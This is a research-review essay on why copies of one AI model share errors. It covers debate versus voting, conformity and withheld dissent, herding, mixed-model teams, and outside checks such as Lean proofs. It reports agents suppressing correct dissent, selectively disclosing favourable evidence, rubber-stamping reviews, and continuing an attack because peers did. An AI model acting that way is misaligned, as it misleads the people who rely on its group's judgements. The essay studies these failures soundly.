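In both committees, each member misses half the mistakes, and any two members both miss a quarter of them. But someone in the first committee always sees the mistake, while everyone in the second misses the one in budget A. An analyst who looked only at individuals and pairs would wrongly think the committees equally reliable.

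Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 percent), about two and a half times the rate that the overlap between pairs would predict. That multiple is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems (the 90 percent interval is 1.7 to 3.4). Voting can't correct these failures, since no model gave the right answer. Joint failures also became more common on a set of graduate-level science questions when Chen removed the answer options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often models fail together.

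Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes overlap heavily. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. By Kish's formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

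A panel of ten weaker judges, made from five smaller models with two sets of instructions each, had an effective size of about 3.5. Its majority was right only about 60 percent of the time, counting ties as wrong, compared with 93 percent for the three strong judges. A larger effective group size doesn't help if the members aren't good enough at the task.

It isn't clear why strong models share so many of their errors. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the smaller models had found each question, the correlation among the strong models barely changed on one dataset and fell only slightly on the other. This suggests that the overlap isn't mainly due to strong models failing only on questions that are hard for everyone.

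### Copies of one model

Copies of the same model make more similar errors than different models do. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. Their errors had a correlation of 0.91 for two estimates from the same model and 0.59 for estimates from two different models. By Kish's formula, thirty copies of one model would provide as much information as 1.1 independent estimators, and an unlimited number of different models would provide only as much as 1.7.

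Those estimators worked separately, whereas Bertalanič and Fortuna examined what happens when copies of a model discuss their answers. In their main experiments, up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered a question independently and then revised their answers twice after reading each other's. On three tests, the answers of 30 debating copies varied only as much as those of one or two independent copies would have (1.2 on two of the tests and 1.8 on the third).

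The low numbers had different causes. On a multiple-choice test of subjects such as physics and formal logic, agreement was already about 0.97 before the agents read each other's answers, on a scale where 1 means that all of them gave the same answer. When nearly all the copies are wrong at that point, they share a blind spot, and encouraging dissent would do little good because hardly any agent has a different answer to defend. On a test of arithmetic word problems, where the agents had to write a number, agreement started at only 0.51. Many agents gave up their own answers after reading the others', and agreement rose to 0.78.

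To find out how much of the change came from reading other agents' answers, Bertalanič and Fortuna had some agents revise after seeing only their own previous answer. On the word problems, 30 of these agents had as much variety as about six independent ones. With debate, the figure was 1.8, which shows that the agents influenced each other.

This influence wasn't mainly a conformity failure, however, since more agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one than from right to wrong. Accuracy rose from about 10 percent to more than 25 percent, and the groups that debated did almost as well as those that only reviewed their own work. Because so few answers were right at the start, much of the lost variety must have been different wrong numbers.

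The measure also counts agreement on right answers, so a team of 30 perfect accountants would have an effective size of one. Another of the models, Qwen3-8B, was right 87 percent of the time by itself, and five copies had an effective size of 1.02 after debating, largely because they agreed on correct answers. Most of the models were also small, with 7 to 32 billion weights, though a limited check with one of Google's lighter Gemini models gave similar results.

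Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, avoided both problems by counting only joint errors and testing stronger models. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions for reading hints. Copies of a model separately read a record of the opening rounds and inferred which convention each player was using. The researchers then counted how often three copies all got the same player's convention wrong.

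| Players who had received a hint | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy is wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three copies are wrong | 16% | 9% |
| All three would be wrong if independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| Independent readers that three copies are worth | 1.64 | 1.11 |

(The last row gives the number of independent readers who would all be wrong equally often, which is a different measure from Kish's.)

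Opus 5.5, the stronger model, was better in every way that matters to someone using a single copy, and its teams failed together less often. But extra copies added much less than they did for GPT-5.4-mini. When the first copy was wrong, the chance that at least one of two further copies would be right was about one in two for GPT-5.4-mini and only about one in five for Opus 5.5. At its maximum reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as much text per answer but was no more accurate about these players, and three copies were still worth only 1.10 readers.

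The copies never saw each other's answers, so conformity can't explain these results. But they all read the same record, which could mislead any reader. Four different Claude models, less accurate on average than Opus 5.5, were tested in teams of three on the same records, and all three members of a team were wrong 7.5 percent of the time. The record therefore seems to explain much of the overlap in errors, and the shared model seems to explain some of the rest.

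People share errors too. Beaumaster and Schrater analysed existing data on people forecasting world events and found that three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. For the Claude copies, the figure ranged from 4.7 to 18.6. Such multiples tend to grow as errors become rarer, so they aren't a fair way to compare how alike the copies are with how alike people are.

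### Programs, choices and plans

An organization of copies would spend much of its time on work that isn't multiple choice. Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and traced many of the programs' shared failures to ambiguous or particularly hard parts of the specification. An unclear instruction can mislead every agent at once, but its author can correct it without changing the model. Voting also helped more than it did on the law questions. On average, a single program failed on 387 of a million inputs, while a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. About two thirds of the possible trios never failed. These programs came from 23 models, though, so the result doesn't show how well a vote among copies would work.

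Anthropic has seen copies of its models make very similar choices. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch, a separate working version of the code, the same name. Agents in several runs of a writing workshop called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents working on similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

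Choosing the same title isn't a mistake, and Anthropic presents these cases as examples rather than measurements. It also expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared answers more systematically in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They collected answers to open-ended prompts in 13 languages from 23 models and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Average similarity was 0.86 for repeated answers from one model, 0.75 for answers from different models and 0.66 for answers from different people.

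Plans show the same tendency, but instructions can greatly reduce it. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents write research proposals in groups of 300, all from the same model. They scored variety by checking how much of each proposal's content, such as its problem, motivation and approach, also appeared in similar proposals from the group. In research on machine learning systems, human researchers' papers scored 85 out of 100. Proposals from Qwen3.8-27B scored 32 when the agents chose their own topics and 74 when each was assigned one. Proposals from a larger model, K2 Horizon, scored 49 and 83.

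Assigning topics made the proposals more varied but did little to help the agents find the approaches that human researchers later took. The agents matched the problems and motivations in later papers far more often than they matched the methods those papers proposed. In tests with two of the models, making the groups up to 17 times larger brought only small gains, which soon levelled off. Agents can therefore cover many subjects and still consistently miss the same kinds of solution.

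Plans for the same task also vary, at least in their details. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), researchers had an agent write 30 separate plans for analysing the same experiment. Nearly all the plans included the same main types of analysis, but the specific algorithms differed. Plans from Claude Fable listed more possibilities than plans from Claude Sonnet, but rarely included an effect or strategy that Sonnet had missed entirely.

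None of these studies of plans inserted a mistake and counted how many copies found it. Anthropic came closer when it had agents running on Mythos Preview look for security flaws in 15 software projects. Agents that each searched an assigned section of code found 21 flaws. A group of 45 agents that shared a forum and chose where to look found 266, using about four times as much text. Many of the group's extra finds came from searching more widely, but only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the group missed nine that the separate agents caught. Copies of one model can therefore find different flaws when they organize the search differently, although comparing their finds can't reveal the flaws that both groups missed.

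## Whether AI agents voice disagreement, 2023–2026

Copies of one model often agree before they communicate. When they disagree, a copy with the right answer can correct the others if it states that answer and they take it into account. In an early test, described in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had three copies of a ChatGPT model answer a question separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own. On arithmetic problems with six two-digit numbers, a single copy was right 67 percent of the time, a majority vote 69 percent and a debate 82 percent. In some debates, every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one.

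Du and colleagues also noticed that the copies were rather "agreeable", which they thought might come from training on human feedback. Prompts that made the copies more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

### Debate against voting

Debate collects more answers than a simple vote because each copy answers again in every round, which gives it an advantage unrelated to discussion. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) compared debate with a vote among an equal number of answers, and the vote did significantly better. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), debate always lowered accuracy on a set of common-sense questions. In an experiment in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), agents became less accurate the more rounds of discussion they had before voting.

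In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran seven tests with five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. On average, a single copy was right 72 percent of the time, the best form of debate 74 percent and a vote without debate 77 percent. On arithmetic, where Du and colleagues had found a large benefit from debate, the vote was right 99 percent of the time and debate between 43 and 84 percent, depending on its form.

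They model each agent as keeping a tally of answers and adding every answer it reads. If 60 percent of the agents' tallies support the right answer, about 60 percent of the new answers will too, so the expected share stays at 60 percent. A particular group may drift towards the right answer or away from it, but debate brings no improvement on average. The proof assumes that agents count answers without checking them, so debate could still help, but only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones.

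### When a correct minority grows

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, tried to explain why debate helps in some experiments and not in others. In their theory, each agent has a private answer and makes a public statement, and it sees only the statements of the others. Three rates determine what happens:

- The withholding rate, c, is how often an agent whose private answer differs from the visible majority's states the majority's answer instead.
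- The internalization rate, a, is how often an agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer privately.
- The net correction rate, γ (the Greek letter gamma), is how much more readily visible disagreement moves agents from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

Suppose that 100 agents have the right answer in an organization of many thousands that are wrong. Each of the 100 sees a wrong majority. Those that withhold their answer persuade nobody, and a share a of them adopt the wrong answer. Those that speak lead some of the others to reconsider, although a few of the speakers may give way too. On balance, each speaker adds γ correct agents. The correct minority therefore grows if (1 − c)γ, the gain from speaking, is larger than ca, the loss from silence. The two are equal at a critical withholding rate:

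c* = γ / (γ + a)

If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, c* is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. The table shows what happens to the 100 agents on either side of that threshold.

| Withholding rate | Agents that speak | Correct agents gained | Agents that stay silent | Correct agents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 60 | 36 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.55 | 45 | 27 | 55 | 27.5 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 18 | 70 | 35 |

In this theory, silence does lasting harm only if agents also change their minds. If a is zero and γ is positive, c* is 1, so the minority can grow at any withholding rate below 1. Likewise, Maria could keep quiet about the double-counted grant at one meeting and raise it at the next, unless she had convinced herself in between that it wasn't an error.

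The theory deals with failures caused by conformity. If every agent starts with the same wrong answer, nobody disagrees or reconsiders, and the error stays. But if agents start with different wrong answers, their disagreement can prompt them to reconsider. This may be how some of Du and colleagues' groups found an answer that no member had at first, as some of the human groups choosing a pilot did.

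### Public and private answers

To estimate these rates, Mansuri and colleagues had five instances of a model act as a hiring panel in a hidden-profile task. A shared briefing listed three findings in favour of the weaker candidate and one in favour of the stronger, but the panel's private notes, taken together, shifted the evidence in favour of the stronger candidate. In each of three rounds, every instance published a recommendation and could disclose one note. In a separate request containing the same information, the researchers also asked each instance for its own answer and promised that nobody on the panel would see it.

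One study tested nine models with different instructions. One version told the agents that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement, another gave no such guidance, and a third said that contradicting the group in public had serious drawbacks. Agents withheld disagreement least often under the first version and most often under the third. The further a team's withholding rate rose above its own threshold, the less discussion improved on a vote taken beforehand. The same pattern appeared on two other tests, including one of medical diagnosis, but was unclear on a third.

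How much agents withheld depended about as much on the type of evidence as on the instructions. They withheld least when one private fact was enough to rule out an option, and most when their private facts were weak compared with what everyone knew.

In a further experiment with four of the models, the researchers replaced each agent's public statement with the majority's answer, and discussion then brought almost no gain. When they published the agents' private answers instead, only GPT-4o-mini's teams improved. In the other three models, public and private answers already matched, so there was no hidden dissent to reveal.

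This result casts doubt on the word "withholding". Mansuri and colleagues counted every case in which an agent publicly moved to the majority's answer, even if new evidence had persuaded it. In models that reason step by step before they answer, most cases looked like persuasion, because the disclosed evidence favoured the majority and the agent's private answer had moved as well.

### Why reasoning reduced the gain

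Users can switch off or reduce step-by-step reasoning in many models. Mansuri and colleagues did so with six, and all six gained more from discussion. Withholding did not change consistently, but the agents' private answers generally followed the majority less often. In the formula, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.25 while γ stays at 0.6 raises the threshold from 0.55 to 0.71. The net correction rate also rose in all six models, which raises the threshold further.

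One likely reason that thinking less helped is how the agents shared evidence. Reasoning models tended to disclose notes that supported their own answer, while GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion, although it used that evidence less well.

In the hiring task, selective sharing could mislead even a careful agent. Some panel members had notes with five findings for the stronger candidate and four for the weaker. If two colleagues who prefer the weaker candidate each disclose their one note in that candidate's favour, the count becomes five to six, and an agent that adds up the evidence correctly will switch to the wrong candidate. Telling the agent to be brave would not help, because it has drawn a reasonable conclusion from a biased selection of facts rather than given in to pressure.

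### Hidden profiles in groups of AI agents

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Groups of agents were right 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, whereas single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 percent of the time. People also tried three of the tasks. With all the facts, individual people were right 60 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 73 percent. When the facts were divided among group members, human groups were right 39 percent of the time after discussion and GPT-4.1 groups 23 percent. On these tasks, GPT-4.1 was better than people at weighing evidence but worse at pooling it. Agents could use facts that others disclosed, but they seldom tried to find out what the others knew.

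In August 2026 Anthropic reported a similar test on newer models. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. Each model completed 400 episodes. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 percent of the time. The other models' groups did so between 17 and 36 percent of the time, worse than the 50 percent expected from choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

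Mythos 5's result shows that a group of copies can solve most of these problems. Anthropic found that performance rose with a model's general ability, whereas Li and colleagues, testing older models, had found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well a group would do.

Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, studied the agent that makes the final decision after reading notes from a discussion. Each note named the agents that had held the fact. When the facts formed a hidden profile, removing the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points, because the deciding agent had given extra weight to facts with several names attached. The researchers had given the same fact to every agent, so those names didn't represent independent observations. A company's copies could easily create the same illusion,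 since four instances that have read one bank statement are still only one source.

In free discussions, the deciding agent did worse with the complete transcript than with no notes. Imel and colleagues concluded that useful evidence had been lost during the conversation, before anyone summarized it.

### Trust and scepticism

Agents that trust their colleagues too little can ignore the only one with a decisive fact, but an agent that believes every report is easy to deceive. Anthropic tested the second weakness by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent received no warning, but the reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by comparing them. As the rate of lying increased across tests, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 percent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to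 about 62 percent.

Anthropic warns that making agents generally more sceptical or more trusting would fix one of these problems and worsen the other. Hussain and Nielbo measured that trade-off in 23 models in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (2026). They had each model answer questions alone, then told it that four peers had all given a different answer. When the peers were wrong, models abandoned 23 percent of their correct answers to general multiple-choice questions and 71 percent of their correct answers to short factual questions without options. As in Asch's experiments, one correct dissenter among the peers reduced conformity.

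The researchers then tried six ways of making models resist wrong peers. Nearly every improvement also made models reject correct peers more often. The strongest method from earlier work raised the share of correct answers that models kept by 7.9 percentage points, but lowered the share of useful corrections they accepted by 15.3 points. The method would have looked successful if the study had tested only wrong peers.

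Asking a model to reason first was the exception, but only on subjects where it could work out the answer itself. On those subjects, it kept 7.2 points more of its right answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. This fits with the harm that Mansuri and colleagues found, because a model can check an algebra problem by itself but can't deduce what is in another agent's private notes. Hussain and Nielbo's result also suggests why Mythos 5 could do well on both of Anthropic's tests, since an agent that can judge a claim on its merits has less need for a general policy of trust or suspicion.

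### Herding

Agents can influence each other without any discussion. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues adapted a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. They created 168,480 agents from 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents chose independently. Others were in groups that saw how many recommendations each song had already received, and half of these groups also saw the most popular songs listed first.

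Agents that saw the counts were drawn towards early favourites. With every model, when the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. With sorted lists, the models' recommendations differed from independent judgement by an average of about four times as much as people's choices had, and with unsorted lists by about nine times as much. Reasoning models generally differed less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure with sorted lists.

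People also recovered better, with later choices in 15 of the 16 human groups moving back towards the songs that independent listeners preferred. The AI groups moved in no consistent direction. The comparison is rough because people listened to music and could sample as many songs as they liked, while the agents read lyrics and had to choose four. Because songs have no correct ranking, Hashemi and colleagues measured how long an arbitrary early lead lasted rather than how often a group made a mistake.

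Similar behaviour can occur when a task has a correct answer. In Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues' *POIROT* (2026), agents had to work out which part of their own system had caused a failure. They did best when each reviewed the record independently and then voted. When they read each other's assessments first, they tended to blame the same part, often the wrong one, and questioning each other did not fix this. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack that Anderson describes likewise cited their peers' conduct as a reason to continue.

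### Whether a private answer is a belief

A model's private answer is the output of a second request that adds a promise of privacy, and Mansuri and colleagues do not claim that it is what the model believes. The wording of the request affects the answer. When the researchers asked for the public and private answers in a single reply, the private answer was more likely to remain opposed to the majority, in which case the same episode counted as withholding instead of internalization. Weaker models sometimes changed their private answers when nobody had disagreed and no new evidence had appeared.

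"Internalization" also suggests that an agent first says something it rejects and gradually comes to accept it, but the experiment did not show this happening. An agent counted as having internalized the majority's view if its public and private answers both matched that view in the same round.

There is even less reason to call these answers beliefs when the experimenter supplies them. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) set up discussions of policies such as a full-time return to the office. YS gave 16 of the 20 agents reasons to oppose the policy, but also told them that they wanted to "fit in and not be the difficult one". Depending on the model, 64 to 94 percent of these agents failed to voice opposition, with neutral remarks counted as conformity. When YS removed the instruction to fit in and the claim that most others approved, conformity was still 52 to 92 percent.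 The result shows that models often fail to voice an assigned opinion in a group, but not that they would hide a conclusion they had reached themselves.

Open disagreement can be just as misleading. Arman (2026), in *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, had groups of five agents discuss false claims, such as that Napoleon was unusually short, and then gave them the correct facts. Whenever their answers became too similar, a prompt told each agent to find a flaw in the consensus. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini groups abandoned the false claim 17.7 percentage points more often, but it made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash groups. In a sample of Gemini's replies to the prompt, 94 percent offered a new argument for the same false conclusion.

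Maria doubted the budget the night before the meeting, whether or not anyone asked her about it. These experiments can't show that an instance has anything comparable between requests. "Belief" is reasonable shorthand for the answer a model gives when told that nobody else will see it, as long as the word implies nothing more. Publishing GPT-4o-mini's private answers made its teams more accurate, so those answers contained information missing from its public statements. A secret ballot among instances of the other three models would have revealed almost nothing new.

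## Restoring challenge in an organization built from one model, 2024–2026

When all the copies in an organization built from one model privately agree, a secret ballot can't reveal any dissent, so objections have to come from other models, from copies that do different work, or from a check that doesn't depend on any model's opinion. Copies sometimes disagree at first, though, and a simpler remedy then is to keep them apart until each has finished its own work.

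*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) describes experiments in which teams of ten identical agents either debated or revised their answers alone, and then voted. In the main experiments, debate never did significantly better than revising alone. On hard exam questions, teams running on Qwen2.5-7B were right 60.7 percent of the time after debating and 66.7 percent after working alone. Across the models and tests, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as working alone. A single Qwen agent with room to check its own work also scored 66.7 percent, using about a twenty-eighth of the text used in the debate.

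Teams often lost correct answers during debate. Teams running on another small model, Ministral-3-8B, failed 100 times on arithmetic problems that they solved when working alone. In 96 of those cases at least one debater had started with the right answer, and in 56 a majority had. Agents in these teams agreed less with debate than without it, so the extra text seems to have confused them rather than persuaded them. In a small test, a model that reasons step by step did better with debate, getting 90 percent right compared with 87 percent without it, but the difference was only three questions.

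Keeping the copies separate protects a right answer that one of them already has. If they all start with the same wrong answer, keeping them separate only lets them reach it with less computation.

### Mixing models

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) built teams from three small models by different developers. Some agents also had a persona, an instruction such as "You are a careful logician". The table gives the results when agents voted on questions from seven tests.

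| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy with any number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 16 | 65.5% |
| One model, different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models, no personas | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% |

Two agents that differed in both ways were right 67.7 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for 16 identical agents. However, the figures for one-model teams are averages over the three models. A company would run 16 copies of the best model, and the two mixed agents might not have beaten those.

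Bertalanič and Fortuna applied the harder standard by comparing a mixed team, with five agents from each of two models, to ten agents from whichever model did better. The mixed team scored lower in six of eight comparisons. After debate, for example, a team of Qwen and Llama agents solved 33.7 percent of the arithmetic problems, while a team of only Qwen agents solved 58.8 percent.

The choice of baseline doesn't explain the whole conflict, because in the same six comparisons the mixed teams also scored below the average of their two models' own teams. Mixing helped in the other two comparisons. Mixed teams of Llama and Ministral agents solved 62 percent of the arithmetic problems after debate, while the single-model teams solved 39.3 and 20.7 percent. Each mixed result comes from one run on 100 questions, so chance could account for the smaller gaps.

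*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026), from a research institute at Fudan University, gives a better estimate of how much careful mixing helps. The researchers chose teams of three from 11 small models. Random teams averaged about 71.9 percent on seven tests, and teams of the most accurate models averaged 74.7 percent. When the researchers also favoured models that erred on different questions and spread their guesses differently, the average rose to 75.5 percent. Most of the improvement over random teams therefore came from choosing accurate models, and less than one point came from choosing complementary ones. All the teams were mixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether mixed teams do better than teams built from a single model.

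Another developer's model can catch a mistake that every copy of one model would miss. The benefit is limited because models from different companies share many errors, and a weaker model adds its own.

### Recognizing the better answer

A mixed team may produce one answer that is better than anything copies of one model would write, even if its average answer is worse. The team benefits only if it can identify that answer. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) call this the selection bottleneck in *When Agents Disagree*.

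Suppose the charity wants a fundraising plan, and an expert could score any plan from 0 to 100. Copies of the best available model all write plans worth 80. Three different models write plans that average 74, but the best of their three plans averages 86. If the charity picks among the three at random, it can expect 74, and if it always picks the best, 86. Let s measure how far its choices get from the first figure to the second, with 0 for random choice and 1 for perfect choice. The plan it ends up with is then worth 74 + 12s on average, which is more than 80 only if s is above 0.5. In general, the threshold is

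s* = (B − M) / (O − M)

where B is the quality of the copies' answers, M is the average quality of the mixed team's answers, and O is the average quality of its best answer. A charity that chooses fairly well (s = 0.75) gets a plan worth 83 from the mixed team. One that chooses badly (s = 0.25) gets 77 and would have done better with copies. If a weaker model pulled the team's average down to 68 without changing its best answer, the threshold would rise to 12/18, or about 0.67. In a pilot study with eight tasks, Maryanskyy and colleagues put the threshold for their own teams at about 0.57.

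The main experiment used 42 open-ended tasks, such as reviewing code or advising on organ allocation. Each team produced three answers and turned them into one, which judges compared with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 50 percent means the team did no better than the single answer.

| Team | How it reached one answer | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
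| Three different models | A panel of other models picked one | 81% | 61% |
| Three copies of Opus | A panel of other models picked one | 51% | 50% |
| Three different models | The members voted | 50% | 51% |
| Three different models | Another model blended the answers | 18% | 31% |

In the first two rows, the original judges had also picked the answers they were scoring, so the independent figures are more trustworthy. The original judges also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict when scoring the mixed team in the first row. Still, the order of the results hardly changed with new judges. In an unplanned comparison, which needs repeating before anyone relies on it, replacing one of the three strong models with a cheaper, weaker one raised the independent win rate to 73 percent and cut the cost by 60 percent.

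The selection bottleneck explains part of the conflict over mixed teams. When Bertalanič and Fortuna combined Qwen and Llama, at least one agent initially had the right answer to 74.7 percent of the exam questions, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had four options. After debate, the team got only 48.3 percent right. The bottleneck doesn't explain why voting helped Yang and colleagues' teams but not Maryanskyy and colleagues'. The likely reason is that agents who are right can all vote for the same option when a question has a definite answer, whereas good essays differ from one another.

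None of the models on the panel had written any of the answers. An organization made of copies of one model also needs a judge that doesn't share the copies' blind spot. Otherwise, the judge may reject the one draft that gets the budget right.

### Different jobs for one model

Personas are easy to assign, but they do little to improve teams of copies of one model. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, personas raised the best accuracy of one-model teams by half a percentage point. On a test of school science, personas made the agents' written reasoning more varied than mixing models did, but added only 0.2 points of accuracy, compared with 2.5 for mixing models. An instruction to "act as a sceptical auditor" may therefore change how an instance writes more than what it overlooks. Personas did help when the models already differed, raising the best accuracy from 71.5 to 76.9 percent. Job titles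 also made little difference in Anthropic's game-building experiment, whether the prompt listed specialist teams or made one agent chief executive.

Dividing up the search is more promising. In Anthropic's hunt for security flaws, some agents worked separately on assigned sections of code, while others worked as a group and chose where to look. The two methods had only 12 finds in common. The group's agents had identical instructions but came to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. About half of the group's 266 finds were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Inside those areas, the two methods found flaws at a similar rate for the amount of text they used, so coordination may not have made the agents more efficient.

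The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both searches missed. The separate agents found 12 of the roughly 133 flaws that the group found in the shared areas, or 9 percent. If the searches were independent, the separate agents' 21 finds would also be about 9 percent of all the flaws there, for a total of about 230. The two searches together found about 140, which would leave about 90 missed. The true total is probably higher, because copies tend to find the same easy flaws and the estimate excludes any kind of flaw that the model never detects.

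Companies often have a senior agent review what the others report. To see whether it really checks their work, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, gave eight models material containing deliberate traps:

- As judges, the models read legal arguments that misstated a fact, along with a case record that had it right. They repeated the error in 2.9 percent of rulings.
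- As conference chairs, they read a scientific paper with one specific review and three vague ones that opposed the paper's real outcome. Depending on the model, they sided with the vague majority on 20 to 71 percent of papers.
- As chairs of parliamentary inquiries, they cited witnesses who had stated two limits on their own evidence, such as a small sample. They left out both limits in 20 to 65 percent of citations.

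Chairs that sided with the majority weren't always deferring to it. The models reached the same decision 31 percent of the time when they read the paper without any reviews, and 48 percent of the time when the majority's reviews were vague. A prompt that spelled out the chair's duties reduced the latter rate to 28 percent, but it also made chairs less likely to follow a majority whose reviews were specific, lowering that rate from 99 percent to 91. Instructions to resist colleagues have the same side effect in debates. A second layer of review added almost nothing, because the agent that made the final decision followed the first chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases.

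The senior agents did best when a written record could settle the question, although they may have remembered some of the court cases from training. They were much easier to sway when they had to judge how strong an argument was.

### A check that no majority can overrule

The clearest case of an outside check comes from mathematics, where a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running one Claude model used Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s. One agent led 999 helpers. They claimed tasks and shared notes through a database, and a grader checked each proof they submitted. They finished in 28.7 hours.

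A few months earlier, Anthropic's first computer-checked proof had taken dozens of agents 11 days and about six billion tokens, the word fragments that models write in. The larger team used a third as many tokens, but it had a head start because the researchers gave it 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the earlier project.

A checker like this rejects a false step no matter how many copies believe it, and a copy with a valid proof doesn't need to persuade anyone. In selection-bottleneck terms, s is close to 1. Random differences between copies also become useful, since the team needs only one success on each statement.

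The checker also gave the copies a concrete basis for their arguments. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the first project, reports that agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's reasoning. The second agent worked through the point, agreed, and dropped its planned approach. Copies of one model can evidently correct each other when they can test a claim for themselves.

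Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people intended. People wrote the one-line goal for the first project, and according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, a separate program confirmed that the goal matched the version in Lean's main library. Lean itself can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that let Lean accept a tiny bogus proof of the theorem. Anthropic had also run its first proof through two external checkers, a sensible precaution for the same reason that a company shouldn't rely on one model.

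### Strategy, hiring and policy

Software comes fairly close to mathematics in how clearly results can be checked, because a program either runs or doesn't. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into code a computer can run. The project cost $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system, which was good evidence that it worked. The charity has no such test for deciding whether to expand its sports programme or whom to appoint as director.

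The organization can still check parts of the decision by comparing the budget with the bank balance, phoning a candidate's former employer, and writing down how many children a new programme should attract by June. Xie and colleagues' court results suggest that agents will handle such facts well if somebody gives them the record. The rest is a matter of judgement, such as how much a candidate's experience should count.

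Real-world results are independent of the model, but they arrive late and are hard to interpret. If one method of choosing directors picks a good one 70 percent of the time and another 60 percent, an organization would need to appoint about 360 directors by each method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A large company might hire enough junior staff for such a comparison, but no company appoints enough chief executives or completes enough mergers.

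That leaves human reviewers, who are slow. When Wiles announced his proof in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months checking it before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap, and the repair took about a year. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional account of the Japanese company Rakuten, says that agents there resolve issues about ten times faster, but that progress increasingly depends on human judgement. If people must approve everything, the company loses much of the speed it gained from using agents.

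In routine work, copies of one model don't have to catch the mistakes they share, because a person can often find them by checking a sample. Suppose the copies make the same mistake in 2 percent of the 5,000 budgets they prepare each year. A person who checks 150 at random has a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If that person recognizes the mistake, one change to the instructions may fix it in every copy, so the copies' sameness is an advantage here.

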